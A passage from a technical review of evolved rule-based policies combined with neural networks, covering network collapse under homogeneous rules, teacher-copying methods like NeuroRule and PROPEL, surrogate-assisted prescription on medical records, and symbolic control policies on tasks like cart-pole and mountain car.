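They trace the problem to homogeneous rules, whose literals are either all positive or all negative. Rule 3 of the five-rule target from earlier sections is one:

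not p5, not p6 implies not h

Suppose an organism has only this rule. For an example labelled not h, the semantic loss is

loss = −ln((1 − q5)(1 − q6))

where q5 and q6 are the network's probabilities that p5 and p6 are true. The loss falls to zero if the network outputs 0 for both. Examples labelled h have no explanation under this rule, so they contribute nothing. No example ever pushes an output towards "true". Since the same weights read every image, the network can reduce the loss to zero by reading everything as a 2.

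A rule with mixed literals doesn't allow this. Rule 4, for example, is "not p5, not p6, p7 implies h". If the network gives the same output c for every image, the probability of h is (1 − c)² × c. This is at most 4/27, or about 15%, so the loss can't fall below 1.9 unless the network distinguishes the images.

Homogeneous rules are hard to avoid. If the signs of the literals are random, a new rule with eight literals has a 1 in 128 chance of being homogeneous. The chance is 1 in 4 with three literals and 1 in 2 with two, and a rule with one literal is always homogeneous. Simplifying a rule therefore makes the trap more likely. Rules 1 and 3 of the target are both homogeneous, so an organism can fall into the trap by finding a correct rule.

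The network doesn't always collapse in this way, because each round of training is short and other rules in the policy may provide feedback in the opposite direction. When it does, the translator passes on the same context for every row of images. With rule 3, the organism then always answers not h, which is right for 60 of the target's 88 labelled contexts (68%).

Early in a run, the collapsed organism earns the 728 points calculated earlier, whereas an offspring that reads the digits correctly and adds a correct rule for one context gains about 23. Selection squares these scores, so it is about 1,000 times more likely to pick the collapsed organism.

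### Why selection keeps the trapped line

Once a collapsed organism has become the parent, its offspring must compete with a policy that always outputs not h. Consider two organisms that read every digit correctly, one with only rule 3 and the other with only rule 1, "not p1, not p2, not p3 implies h". The table compares their scores with the collapsed parent's, counting every labelled context once.

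| Change from parent to offspring | Points each | Contexts with rule 3 only | Contexts with rule 1 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong to correct | +1 | 0 | 14 |
| Wrong to abstaining | +1 | 12 | 14 |
| Correct to abstaining | −1 | 12 | 42 |
| Correct to wrong | −1 | 0 | 18 |
| No change | 0 | 64 | 0 |
| **Relative fitness** | | **0** | **−32** |

Rule 3 applies in 64 contexts, where the organism gives the same answer as its parent. It abstains in the other 24. Of these, 12 have the label h and 12 have the label not h, so the gains and losses cancel.

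Rule 1 applies in 32 contexts and is right in 14 of them, because the full target overrides it in the rest. It scores −32, the same as an organism with no rules. Against a parent that always answers, the 14 correct decisions score no better than abstaining would.

Even an offspring that made no mistakes would need to get more than 32 of the 60 not-h contexts right before its score rose above zero. A policy built up one context at a time would take many generations to reach that point.

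Real offspring also inherit their parent's rules. If the parent has rule 3, the first of these two organisms is a clone with a better network. Giving that clone rule 1 as well, with higher priority, lowers its score from 0 to −4. It then ranks below the parent in selection, even though it has two of the target's rules and its network reads every digit, while the parent's network can't read digits.

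Meanwhile, a clone whose network is still collapsed makes the same decisions as its parent and scores zero, so it counts as neutral. Selection never picks a detrimental offspring while a neutral one is available. The collapse thus restores the guarantee that retraining had removed, that at least one offspring is no worse than its parent, but here the result is that selection keeps a collapsed organism that should be replaced.

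The clone that reads correctly scores zero on average, but the two groups of 12 contexts won't be exactly equal in size in a sample of 2,000 validation examples, so its score will typically be about 23 points above or below zero. A positive score makes the clone beneficial, and it could then free the run, while a negative score keeps it detrimental for the whole run because the framework never changes the validation set. Such a clone is also unlikely to exist, since training on rule 3 alone doesn't teach a network to recognise a 1.

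### How some runs escape

In one published example, a run got stuck at generation 3, escaped at generation 21 and passed 99% at generation 74. Thoma and colleagues report that most stuck runs escape eventually, but don't explain in detail how.

Random additions probably play a large part. A network that classifies every image as a 2 produces a context with no positive literals, so a newly added rule can apply only if its literals are all negative, which is true of one random context in 256. Nearly all other additions leave the organism's decisions unchanged while the network stays collapsed, so the offspring are neutral, and selection chooses among neutral offspring at random. Because only two of the 22 to 38 offspring are clones, the trapped line gains a rule in almost every generation.

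These rules have no effect on decisions at first, but they change the training signal. A rule that concludes h gives the examples labelled h an explanation for the first time. If the rule's literals are mixed, some of the feedback now pushes the network towards "true". Once the network starts to distinguish the digits, the organism can correctly decide contexts that its parent got wrong.

This way out leaves behind rules that selection never really tested. An organism that was stuck for 18 generations may have picked up more than a dozen of them. Some will have the wrong conclusion, and evolution then has to add exceptions to override them.

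### Attempts to prevent the collapse

Thoma and colleagues added a second training signal, called reconstruction loss, to help the network. A decoder, a network that works in the opposite direction, redrew each image from the first network's output. The loss measured the average squared difference between the original and redrawn pixels. An extra step turned the output into a nearly all-or-nothing choice, so that the decoder could draw only one version of each digit. If the first network read everything as a 2, the decoder would redraw the 1s badly, which should have discouraged the collapse.

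The researchers compared three settings: semantic loss alone, equal weights for the semantic and reconstruction losses, and a reconstruction weight 10,000 times larger than the semantic one. To compare how quickly the runs improved, they added up each run's correct performance over all its generations. The differences were not statistically significant, with p-values between 0.78 and 0.91. They concluded that the semantic loss was enough and that the decoder added unnecessary computation.

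The test may not have been able to detect a benefit. Adding up performance over generations favours long runs, because a run that stays at 68% for 500 generations accumulates 340 points, while one that averages 80% and finishes after 74 generations accumulates only 59. The total measures speed only if runs that finish early are also scored for the remaining generations, and Thoma and colleagues don't mention doing this. They also didn't compare how many runs got stuck under each setting, which would have been a more direct test.

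Other researchers had met the same kind of collapse in systems with fixed rules. *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog* (2019) describes a network that received three images of digits and the information that the third was the sum of the first two. It soon read every digit as 0, since 0 + 0 = 0 satisfies the rule. The remedy was a penalty based on entropy, which measures how evenly the network's average output is spread over the possible digits:

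penalty = 1 − (entropy of the average output)

The scaled entropy ranges from 0, when the network always gives the same answer, to 1, when it uses all answers equally. With a weight of 2 on the penalty, the network still collapsed. A weight of 4 worked in some runs, and a weight of 8 worked consistently.

This penalty looks well suited to the evolutionary system. In the labelled contexts of the five-rule target, 37% of the images are 1s. A network that read them correctly would have a penalty of 0.05, compared with 1 for a collapsed network. But the penalty only requires the network to use both answers, so the rules would still have to provide feedback about which images belong together.

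*Deep Adaptive Semantic Logic (DASL)* (2020) reports the same collapse to zeros and avoids it with a few labelled digits, in some cases only two per class. Training starts with these digits and a small set of unlabelled sums, adds more sums as the network becomes more confident, and finally drops the labelled digits. For the evolutionary experiment, this would mean labelling about four images by hand. The system would then no longer learn from decisions alone, but the labelling would take very little work.

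Extra labels also helped in another DeepProbLog experiment, where two networks had to recognise two coins from labels that indicated only whether the coins showed the same side. Adding ten fully labelled examples reduced the share of runs that found no solution from 56% to 7%.

### Keeping more than one survivor

As a remedy, Thoma and colleagues propose that future work use a less greedy search that keeps a diverse population. They mention quality-diversity algorithms, which look for many good solutions that behave differently. The best-known one, MAP-Elites, sorts candidates into cells by some feature of their behaviour and keeps the best in each cell, so a candidate can survive even if a very different one scores higher.

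Qian, Xue and Wang (2024) proved in *Quality-Diversity Algorithms Can Provably Be Helpful for Optimization* that keeping diverse solutions can make a large difference. They compared MAP-Elites with a standard evolutionary algorithm that keeps only the candidates with the best scores. On two families of hard problems, including covering a set of items with as few groups as possible, MAP-Elites reached the best approximation guarantee possible in polynomial time. The standard algorithm needed exponential time on some instances. Diverse solutions helped MAP-Elites escape local optima. The proof doesn't cover rule sets with networks attached, but a stuck state is the same kind of local optimum.

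Much would depend on how the cells are defined. If they were based only on the rules, such as their number or length, a collapsed organism could still occupy several cells. A better feature would be the share of images that the network classifies as 1s. Collapsed organisms would all fall into the two cells at the extremes, and an organism that had begun to tell images apart could survive in a middle cell with a lower score. The program would also need an absolute score, because relative fitness compares an offspring only with its own parent. Keeping several parents would also mean training more offspring, unless each parent had fewer.

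A population doesn't always help. *EvoPlan* (2026) evolves robot plans with a language model and compares this with repeatedly repairing a single plan, using the same feedback. On 100 block-stacking puzzles, two runs with a population solved 82 and 74, which did not improve on the success rate of repairing one plan. The population did find shorter plans, averaging 1.25 unnecessary actions instead of 2.24. But a language model that reads a description of its error can often correct it directly, whereas Thoma and colleagues use random mutations, so their system has more to gain from diversity.

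Restarts are simpler. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026), which evolves symbolic programs for visual puzzles, runs several independent searches. It also avoids duplicate programs within a generation and adds new random programs or extra mutations when progress stalls. If one run in six fails by chance, two independent runs would both fail only one time in 36. The benefit would be smaller if failures were concentrated on certain targets. They may well be, because always giving one answer scores highest when most examples have the same label.

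Two changes that need less computation might also help, though Thoma and colleagues tested neither. One is to reject any offspring whose network gives the same reading for every image, which a program can check without labels. The other is to give the labels h and not h equal total weight in the fitness score. The correct reader with only rule 3 would then gain 12/28 on the h examples and lose 12/60 on the others, so it would score higher than the collapsed parent.

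### How far the results reach

The experiment's design favoured the method. The target policies were artificial and used the same rule format as the learner, so a perfect solution always existed. In a real problem, even the best available rules might be wrong in many cases. The training labels also contained no errors. Networks with fixed rules can tolerate many wrong labels. In the DeepProbLog experiments, accuracy at adding two digits fell only from 97.2% to 94.5% when 40% of the training labels were replaced at random. When the rules are evolving too, wrong labels could also cause selection to favour worse rules.

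Perception was unusually easy because the network had to distinguish only two digits, and all eight atoms used the same two. Anything it learned about p1 therefore helped it classify the other seven. For the hallway heater, "cold", "window open" and "frost" would look nothing alike, and the network would get feedback on frost only once a rule included it. Training would probably be slower, although a homogeneous rule could no longer make the network misclassify every atom at once through a single shared digit detector.

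The earlier caveats about larger targets, control tasks and the lack of a direct comparison with rival systems also apply here. Some of those systems handle more complicated images. *Visual Perceptual to Conceptual First-Order Rule Learning Networks*, for example, reports strong results without labels for individual objects on Kandinsky patterns, which are computer-generated arrangements of coloured shapes.

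Thoma and colleagues have published their code and data generators, and each run used a single graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, so other groups could repeat the experiment fairly cheaply. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no independent replication or follow-up.

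## Networks as teachers, predictors and critics of evolved rules

The finished policy in Thoma and colleagues' system includes a network because the rules can't read images. Hospital records and sensor readings already come as numbers that a rule can test directly, so a policy that uses them doesn't need a network once the search is over. A network can still guide the search as a teacher, a predictor or a critic, but the finished rules can inherit its mistakes.

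### Copying a trained network

NeuroRule, the system of Kodavanti and colleagues, scores a rule set by how often it gives the same answer as a trained network. Used alone, this score leads to long rule sets, because any extra condition that wins agreement on one more patient raises it. The researchers therefore added a second goal:

conciseness = −(total number of conditions in all the rules)

The algorithm, NSGA-II, ranks one rule set above another only if it is at least as good on both goals and better on one, instead of adding the two scores together. A rule set with 95% agreement and three conditions ranks above one with 94% and five, but neither above nor below one with 96% and eight. Evolution therefore preserves a range of compromises between agreement and number of conditions, and the researchers took the most accurate rule set from each run.

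They used three medical datasets, on breast tumours, heart disease and diabetes. To test extrapolation, they trained the network only on patients whose measurements lay in the middle 80%, 90% or 95% of the data, and kept the patients with extreme values for a test. Each run evolved 100 rule sets for 200 generations. For comparison, the researchers used EVOTER to evolve rules from the original diagnoses, without a teacher.

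The conciseness goal made the rule sets much shorter. On the diabetes data with the 80% range, it cut the average from 102.9 conditions to 5.8. Across all nine combinations of dataset and range, the average was between 39 and 197 conditions without the goal and between 1.5 and 14 with it. Average accuracy inside the training range hardly changed, at 84.4% without the goal and 84.7% with it. The network's accuracy was 86.4%.

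Kodavanti and colleagues write that copying a network consistently gives shorter rules than learning from the diagnoses, but with the conciseness goal this was true in only six of the nine cases.

### Do the rules extrapolate better than the network?

The table shows accuracy on patients outside the training range, averaged over ten runs. "Short" means that evolution also had the conciseness goal.

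| Dataset and training range | Network | Rules from diagnoses | Rules from network | Short rules from diagnoses | Short rules from network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, 80% | 75.9% | 89.2% | 90.9% | 92.2% | 92.5% |
| Breast cancer, 90% | 88.7% | 90.8% | 93.8% | 93.2% | 93.7% |
| Breast cancer, 95% | 98.7% | 92.7% | 93.3% | 93.7% | 93.0% |
| Heart disease, 80% | 77.7% | 84.2% | 82.9% | 84.9% | 84.8% |
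| Heart disease, 90% | 74.4% | 81.5% | 84.4% | 84.6% | 83.1% |
| Heart disease, 95% | 71.9% | 83.2% | 85.7% | 83.9% | 84.4% |
| Diabetes, 80% | 69.2% | 67.9% | 70.0% | 70.9% | 69.8% |
| Diabetes, 90% | 69.7% | 68.8% | 70.6% | 70.9% | 70.7% |
| Diabetes, 95% | 71.7% | 70.5% | 70.8% | 70.9% | 71.2% |
| Average | 77.5% | 81.0% | 82.5% | 82.8% | 82.6% |

Kodavanti and colleagues conclude that rules capture general principles and therefore extrapolate better. The rules copied from the network beat it in seven of the nine cases, and the network won on breast cancer and diabetes when its training range was widest. The breast cancer result is based on only about 28 samples. On diabetes, the copied rules and the network were always within one percentage point. Nearly all of the rules' advantage comes from heart disease and from breast cancer with the narrower training ranges.

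When rule sets could grow to any length, copying the network gave only 1.5 points more than learning from the diagnoses, and with the conciseness goal the difference disappeared. The researchers suggest that the network smooths out errors in the diagnoses, so the rules don't fit them. Limiting length also keeps rules from fitting individual errors, which would explain why copying the network gives no further benefit once the conciseness goal is added.

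When the rules extrapolate better than the network, they are a less faithful copy of it. With the 80% range on breast cancer, the copied rules were right on 90.9% of the samples outside the range and the network on 75.9%, so they must disagree on at least 15% of these samples. A doctor who read the rules to learn how the network treats unusual patients would be misled where the two disagree. Inside the range, the network got every test sample right and the rules got 94.7% right, so they agreed on exactly 94.7%. For the other cases, the published accuracies give only limits on agreement, which the researchers don't report separately.

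NeuroRule can also work without the network's training data. It draws random values for each feature, runs the network on them and evolves rules to match its diagnoses. Rules evolved this way were 0.7 to 7.5 points less accurate inside the training range than rules evolved on real patients. Random values can describe patients who couldn't exist, such as one whose tumour cells have a large radius and a tiny area. The network wasn't trained on such cases, but the rules are still evolved to match its diagnoses of them.

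### Scoring rules with a predictor

Learning from diagnoses works because each record contains the right answer. EVOTER learned in the same way to warn of dangerously low blood pressure, using the records of about 4,000 intensive-care patients. Shahrzad and colleagues report that its rules caught 96% of the cases up to 30 minutes ahead, but raised a false alarm in 39% of the others.

Treatment records contain the outcome of the treatment each patient received, but not the outcomes other treatments would have had. Evolutionary surrogate-assisted prescription (ESP) uses a predictor to estimate these missing outcomes, and evolution searches for the rules with the best estimated outcomes.

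Cart-pole offers a check on this method, because rules can also practise on the task itself. EVOTER found good rules within five generations by direct trial. With ESP, it trained a predictor on 100 examples of random behaviour and then needed only three generations. The rule it found was:

push right if 0.16 × (cart velocity)³ > 0.89 × (pole angle), otherwise push left

This rule is almost the same as the one from direct trial. Dividing each rule by its first coefficient shows that one compares the cubed velocity with 5.6 times the angle, and the other with 7.9 times the angle. They give different pushes only when the cubed velocity lies between those two multiples of the angle.

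For diabetes, Shahrzad and colleagues used ten years of records from 130 US hospitals. They trained a neural network on about 66,000 hospital stays to predict whether a patient would go home and whether they would be readmitted. It classified about 80% of new cases correctly. Evolution then produced rule sets that chose among 21 treatments. In the records, 78% of patients went home and 60% had no readmission. Under the best rule set, the network predicted that both figures would be 99%.

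In a later summary, *Evolutionary Surrogate-Assisted Prescription*, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen (2025) write that this policy "achieved" 99%. But the rules had not been used to treat any patients, and the figure is a forecast by a network that is wrong in about one case in five.

### When the predictor is wrong

Picking the highest forecast can make the forecast result much too high. Suppose all 21 treatments would keep 60% of patients out of hospital, but the predictor's estimate for each patient and treatment has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Choosing the treatment with the highest estimate for each patient would give an average forecast of about 79%, although the true figure would still be 60%.

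Hospital records add a systematic error. If doctors prescribe insulin mainly to sicker patients, a predictor may learn that insulin leads to bad outcomes. Testing the predictor on more records from the same hospitals won't expose the mistake, because doctors chose those treatments in the same way.

The rules make the diabetes forecast hard to believe. One prescribes tolazamide if the feature "aged 80 to 90" is at least 2.29 times the feature "newborn". Both are 0 or 1, so the condition is true for every patient whose admission type isn't "newborn". Another rule prescribes glyburide to everyone except those aged 10 to 20. When several rules apply, the policy uses the one with the largest coefficient, so most patients would probably receive the same one or two drugs. Such uniform treatment seems unlikely to prevent almost every readmission.

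The predictor for heart failure was weaker still. On new patients, its predictions of death had a Matthews correlation coefficient of 0.33, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. By this predictor's estimates, the best rule sets did about as well as the best evolved networks, with death rates of 10.8% and 10.7%. But the two "interventions" the policies chose between were ejection fraction and serum creatinine, which are measures of heart and kidney function, not treatments a doctor can prescribe.

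On the diabetes task, evolved networks did better than rules on both goals, readmission (p = 0.0012) and discharge (p = 0.0327). Both differences are statistically significant, though Shahrzad and Miikkulainen call them marginal.

The original version of ESP retrains the predictor on results from the real task, which would soon correct a falsely high forecast for a rule set. The medical experiments lacked this correction because they used only old records.

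In *Interpretable Policies for Reinforcement Learning by Genetic Programming*, Hein, Udluft and Runkler (2017) measured how much errors in a predictor worsen the results of a search that uses it. For cart-pole, they trained small networks on 10,000 recorded steps of random behaviour to predict the next state and reward. They used this model to evolve short formulas and to train a network policy, then tested both on the true dynamics.

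On the learned model, the network policy did slightly better, with a penalty of 27.1 compared with about 27.5 for the formulas. On the true dynamics, the typical formula with a complexity of at least 11 did better than the network. This scale counts roughly one point for each variable, constant and simple operation, and the network policy's complexity was 2,471. The same reversal occurred on a harder simulated industrial task. Hein and colleagues conclude that the network had exploited the model's errors, while the short formulas had less freedom to do so. However, a short policy doesn't necessarily avoid this problem, since the diabetes rule set with the 99% forecast had only seven rules.

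### Why a close copy can still fail

Hein and colleagues also evolved formulas to copy the network policy, using populations ten times larger than those they used to evolve formulas for reward.

The results depended on the task. On mountain car, where a car with a weak engine must rock back and forth to climb a hill, the two methods did about equally well. The task is easy enough that simply pushing in the direction of travel always reaches the top. On cart-pole, copies were worse at almost every level of complexity, and their quality varied more between runs. On the industrial task, which has three controls and a history of 180 measurements, copying failed completely.

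One reason is that a copying score treats all disagreements alike. Imagine a controller that meets 1,000 situations, of which only ten are critical:

| | Ordinary situations matched | Critical situations matched | Total agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula A | 975 of 990 | 10 of 10 | 98.5% |
| Formula B | 990 of 990 | 0 of 10 | 99.0% |

If rules are scored by how closely they copy the teacher, B wins even though it drops the pole in every critical situation. Scoring by reward favours A, because its 15 disagreements with the teacher do no harm. A large enough formula could match the teacher everywhere, but a short one has to differ from it somewhere, and the choice of score determines in which situations it does.

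Errors also compound over a sequence of actions. Suppose a copy makes the wrong choice in 0.1% of the situations that its teacher normally meets. In 200 unrelated yes-or-no decisions, it would make 0.2 errors on average. In a run of 200 linked actions, a single error can take it into a situation that the teacher never met, so it has no example to follow. If every later action is then wrong, the average rises to about 19. This is the worst case, since many tasks allow recovery from a small mistake. Because errors can compound, 99% agreement with the teacher is much weaker evidence of good performance for a controller than for a medical diagnosis.

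The standard remedy is DAgger, which runs the copy, records the situations it reaches, labels them with the actions the teacher would have taken, and adds them to the training examples. After several rounds, the examples include how to recover from the copy's own mistakes. This works only if the teacher is still available to label new situations. The copy is also still trained to match the teacher rather than to earn reward.

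### A critic that shows how to improve

In many reinforcement learning systems, one network chooses actions and another, the critic, estimates Q(s, a), the total future reward from taking action a in state s and then continuing with the current policy.

Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé (2024), in *Human-Readable Programs as Actors of Reinforcement Learning Agents Using Critic-Moderated Evolution*, replaced the network that chooses actions with an evolved program. Their method works as follows:

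1. The best program so far acts in the task, and two critics learn from the results.
2. Every 128 steps, the program computes its actions for a batch of recorded states.
3. The algorithm calculates how the critics' average estimate would change if each action changed slightly, and moves the actions in the direction that raises it. It does this up to 50 times, but stops if the actions drift too far from the program's own.
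4. A genetic algorithm evolves the programs to come closer to the improved actions.

The fitness of a program is:

fitness = (1 − mean squared error) × (share of the state variables that the program uses)

The second factor discourages programs that ignore the state and always give the same action. The gradient runs through the critic only as far as the action, so the program doesn't need to be differentiable. Evolution still fits the program to a target, but the target is always a modest improvement on what the program already does. The recorded states come from the program's own runs, which avoids the main cause of compounding errors.

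Deproost and colleagues tested the method on one small task, moving a point across a square to a goal in the bottom-left corner while avoiding a forbidden area in the middle. Over five runs, the programs ended up about as good as an ordinary network policy. They needed about a tenth as many steps in the task as genetic programming without a critic, but more than the network. The method also took a lot of computation, about eight hours on 40 processor cores for 15,000 steps.

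The programs also had visible flaws. In one of them, the horizontal movement simplifies to −exp(x), where x is the horizontal position. This is −1 or lower everywhere in the square, and −1 is the strongest permitted move to the left, so the program always moves left at full speed. This program and another with a similar formula tend to run into the forbidden area when they start to the right of it. None of the four published programs has a working condition for avoiding the area. The average reward had not prevented this flaw, but a reader can find it in a few minutes, which would be much harder with a network.

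The program can also help train the network. In *Interpretable Policy Extraction with Neuro-Symbolic Reinforcement Learning*, Dutta, Wang and colleagues trained a network on reward and used genetic programming every ten episodes to fit a formula to the network. For part of the training, the formula chose the actions in every tenth episode, and a correction let the network learn from those episodes.

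On cart-pole, this raised the final score from 184 to 196 out of 200. The resulting formula used only the pole's angle and its rate of change. On Lunar Lander, where a spacecraft has to land softly, scores were −275 with the formula and −295 without it, a small gain compared with the variation between runs. The formula had stopped choosing actions by episode 1,800 of 2,000, so these final scores are probably the network's and are little evidence of how well the formula would do alone.

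### Improving the teacher and the program together

A fixed teacher can be hard to copy because it may rely on behaviour that no short program can express. *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning* (Verma, Le and colleagues, 2019) introduced PROPEL, which keeps the teacher close to the program. PROPEL starts with a simple program and repeats two steps.

In the update step, the algorithm adds a small network correction to the program's output:

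action = program(state) + λ × network(state)

Here λ is a small number. Reinforcement learning trains the network while the program stays fixed, so the combination becomes a slightly better controller. In the projection step, a program search uses DAgger to find a new program that imitates the combination. The next update starts from this new program.

Verma and colleagues prove that copying errors don't build up from one round to the next. After T rounds, the average gap between PROPEL's programs and the best possible program is at most proportional to:

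σ × √(1/T + ε) + β

where σ measures the noise in the gradient estimates, ε the copying error and β any systematic error in the gradients. More rounds reduce the first term, but a gap due to ε and β remains. The proof assumes that the cost is a convex function of the policy, which means that it has no local optima to get stuck in. Real control tasks rarely satisfy this.

The main test was TORCS, a car-racing simulator. One accelerator program that PROPEL found sets a target engine speed of 0.45 (on the simulator's scale) if the car is within 0.011 of the centre line, and 0.39 otherwise. The table gives the median lap time in seconds and the share of 25 runs that crashed. A dash means more than half crashed.

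| Controller | G-Track | E-Road | Aalborg | Ruudskogen | Alpine-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written starting program | 313, 0% | 323, 0% | 244, 0% | 340, 0% | 403, 0% |
| Network | 79, 24% | 90, 28% | 101, 40% | –, 68% | –, 92% |
| Program copied from the network | 108, 24% | 127, 28% | 163, 40% | –, 68% | –, 92% |
| PROPEL program | 94, 4% | 119, 4% | 147, 12% | 125, 16% | 257, 16% |
| PROPEL decision tree | 78, 4% | 79, 4% | 110, 16% | 119, 24% | 236, 36% |

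The programs copied from a fixed network crashed exactly as often as the network on every track and were slower. PROPEL's programs were faster than these copies and crashed much less often. Its decision trees matched or beat the network's lap time on two of the three tracks that the network could usually finish.

However, PROPEL started from a hand-written program that never crashed. When Verma and colleagues started it from trained networks instead, it also failed on several tracks. Some of its advantage over the copies may therefore come from the starting program rather than the loop.

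### Are programs better on unseen tracks?

Verma and colleagues also ran each controller on the four tracks it hadn't trained on. PROPEL's programs usually finished the test track in ten of the 20 combinations of training and test track, and the networks usually did so in two. This looks like strong evidence that programs generalise better.

Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, suspected that the programs did better because they drove more slowly. They trained new networks with half the reward for forward speed. On one training track, 13 of 30 networks learned to finish. Ten of those 13 also finished one unseen track, and nine finished another. On a second training track, only four of 15 learned to finish, but all four also finished both unseen tracks. Their lap times on the unseen tracks were close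 to those of the older copied programs, or better.

So networks can generalise on these tracks if their reward makes them cautious. The programs still had a practical advantage, since most of the cautious networks never learned their training track. But Rajabpour and colleagues show that comparing a program with one particular network can't establish that the program generalises because of its form.

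The same doubt applies to NeuroRule. Its network trained for 100 epochs, and the published settings include no measure against overfitting. On the breast cancer data with the 80% range, it was right on 100% of test samples inside the range but only 75.9% of those outside. A network with limits on its weights or shorter training might have extrapolated better, but Kodavanti and colleagues didn't test one.

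### Training programs without a teacher

Later work has tried to remove the copying step. One approach, π-PRL, represents all possible programs up to a given size in a single tree and assigns each program a probability. The policy is a weighted mixture of these programs, so gradient descent can train it directly on reward. After training, the algorithm keeps only the most probable program.

Hu, Zhang and Baier (2026), in *DiPRL*, found that on one simulated walking task, performance fell sharply when π-PRL chose a single program halfway through training, and it never recovered. The loss depends on how much probability the discarded programs had and how much better they were than the one that remained.

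DiPRL adds a penalty on the entropy H of the mixture, which is high when many programs share the probability and zero when one has all of it. The final choice of a program discards at most 1 − exp(−H) of the probability, which is less than 5% if training brings H down to 0.05. On cart-pole, DiPRL found a program with a single if-else statement that reached the maximum score of 500. The method of Hu and colleagues needs neither a teacher nor a separate search over programs, but unlike evolution, it needs a smooth substitute for the program language.

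Other recent systems keep a discrete search and use a language model to propose changes to the code. In *Continuation-Guided LLM Evolution of Program Policies and Goal Compilers in Craftax* (2026), the language model is used only during development, and the finished program runs without it. *EliteTable* (2026) also revises a policy's source code directly, changing both its structure and its numerical constants. It does not compare the system with neural training under equal conditions, and it does not yet identify which part of the system produced the improvements.

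## Evolved policies on control tasks

When a simulator is available, evolution can run every candidate policy on the task itself and score it by total reward, so it needs no teacher or predictor. Deep reinforcement learning also trains neural networks this way. Evolved rules control about as well as networks on small tasks with a few clearly named measurements. Results on harder tasks are mixed, and the policies are longer and less readable.

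### Threshold rules on three small tasks

Shahnazari, Ayyoubzadeh and Keshtparvar (2025), in *BASIL*, evolved ordered lists of rules that compare measurements with thresholds. The first rule whose conditions all hold chooses the action, and a fallback action covers every other case. The user sets a maximum number of rules, and each condition lowers a policy's fitness:

fitness = average reward − λ × (total number of conditions)

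In each generation, BASIL tests 200 policies on five episodes (complete runs of the task) each. It sorts them by number of rules and average threshold in an archive like the one in MAP-Elites, and the archive's strongest policies become parents.

The researchers compared the evolved rules with a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that estimates the future reward of each action. The tasks were cart-pole, mountain car and acrobot, in which a two-link pendulum must swing its tip above a line. Cart-pole gives one point per step, up to 500. The other two subtract about one point per step until the goal is reached, so scores closer to zero are better.

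| Task | Evolved rules | Time | DQN | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 500.0 | under 4 s | 500.0 | 63 s |
| Mountain car | −88.7 | under 40 s | −108.2 | 184 s |
| Acrobot | −75.1 | under 90 s | −94.2 | 509 s |

BASIL needed less computing time than the DQN but far more training episodes. It solved cart-pole in five generations, or about 5,000 episodes, while the DQN needed 360. On mountain car, BASIL used about 7,000 episodes and the DQN 460. The extra episodes hardly matter in a fast simulator, but they would on a physical machine. The scores come from single runs described as typical, with no measure of how much results varied.

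The evolved policy for mountain car was:

1. If velocity > 0, push right.
2. If position is between 0.30 and 0.60 and velocity > −0.07, push left.
3. If position > 0.30, push right.
4. If position < 0.60, push left.
5. If velocity > −0.03, push right.
6. Otherwise, push left.

This list is more complicated than the behaviour it produces. An episode ends at position 0.5, so rule 4 covers every case that reaches it, and the last two lines never act. Rule 3 never acts either, because it requires the car to be rolling back down the right-hand slope at its top speed of 0.07, which it can't reach there. The remaining rules push the car right when it is moving right and push it left otherwise, which is essentially the simple strategy already known to solve this task.

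The acrobot policy has the same problem. The first of its three rules requires the sine of an angle to be below −4, which is impossible, and the third gives the same action as the fallback. Shahnazari and colleagues still describe each rule as a distinct strategy. Evolution stopped as soon as it found a near-optimal policy, probably too early for the penalty on conditions to remove the useless ones.

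The cart-pole policy is shorter. It pushes right if the pole's angle is above −0.02 and its angular velocity is above −0.30, and left otherwise. Unlike the EVOTER rule for the same task, it uses no information about the cart, so it can't respond if the cart drifts towards the end of the track. A test of 500 steps may be too short to reveal a slow drift.

### Formulas with memory

These policies need no memory because the measurements include velocities. Suppose instead that a controller has to bring a mass on a spring to rest at a target, but can measure only its position. The mass passes the same point moving left and moving right, and the controller should push in opposite directions in the two cases. A policy that uses only the current position has to push the same way in both.

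de Vries, Keemink and van Gerven (2024), in *Discovering Continuous-Time Memory-Based Symbolic Policies using Genetic Programming*, added memory variables that change continuously over time. Evolution searches for one formula for each memory variable and one for each action:

rate of change of memory = f(memory, measurements, action, target)

action = g(memory, target)

The test tasks were the spring, the acrobot and a chemical reactor whose temperature has to stay at a set level. Populations of 500 or 1,000 policies evolved for 30 to 100 generations, with 32 simulated runs per policy, so one search took 480,000 to 3.2 million runs. The baseline was a small neural network with five memory variables, evolved with the same population size and number of generations.

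The table gives the score of the best policy from 20 searches. Higher scores, closer to zero, are better.

| Task | Formula without memory | Formulas with memory | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring, noisy measurements | −57 | −50 | −49 |
| Spring, velocity hidden | −903 | −63 | −73 |
| Spring, varying stiffness and damping | −110 | −46 | −48 |
| Acrobot, noisy measurements | −115 | −113 | −98 |
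| Acrobot, velocities hidden | −250 | −110 | −101 |
| Acrobot, two motors | −103 | −101 | −97 |
| Chemical reactor | −1,059 | −845 | −1,018 |

Memory helped in every case, but it was essential only when velocities were hidden. No memoryless policy then succeeded on either the spring or the acrobot. The best one for the spring was:

force = 0.75 × target − 0.11

This formula doesn't even use the position. A constant force shifts the point around which the mass swings, but it can't stop the swinging. The best policy with memory was:

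force = 0.45 × (a1 + target)

rate of change of a1 = 2 × a2 − force + target

rate of change of a2 = −a2 − 0.99 × force + position

The variable a2 follows the position minus the force, with a short delay. The acceleration of the mass equals the force minus the position, apart from random disturbances, so a2 is a delayed estimate of the acceleration with its sign reversed. Adding up acceleration over time gives velocity, and a1 adds up a2, so a1 contains a rough estimate of the velocity, also with its sign reversed. This makes the force oppose the motion and damp the swing.

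The formulas with memory have 12 to 27 elements (operations, variables and constants), compared with 191 to 272 for the networks. They beat the network on three of the seven tasks, but evolution found good formulas less reliably with memory than without it. On the reactor and the spring with varying properties, some searches with memory ended with worse policies than any search without it. de Vries and colleagues attribute this to the much larger number of possible policies.

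The reactor result may also make the formulas look better than they are, because the network was still improving when its budget ran out. The study used only small networks trained by an evolutionary algorithm, so the comparison doesn't show how the formulas would do against deep reinforcement learning.

### Language models as mutation operators

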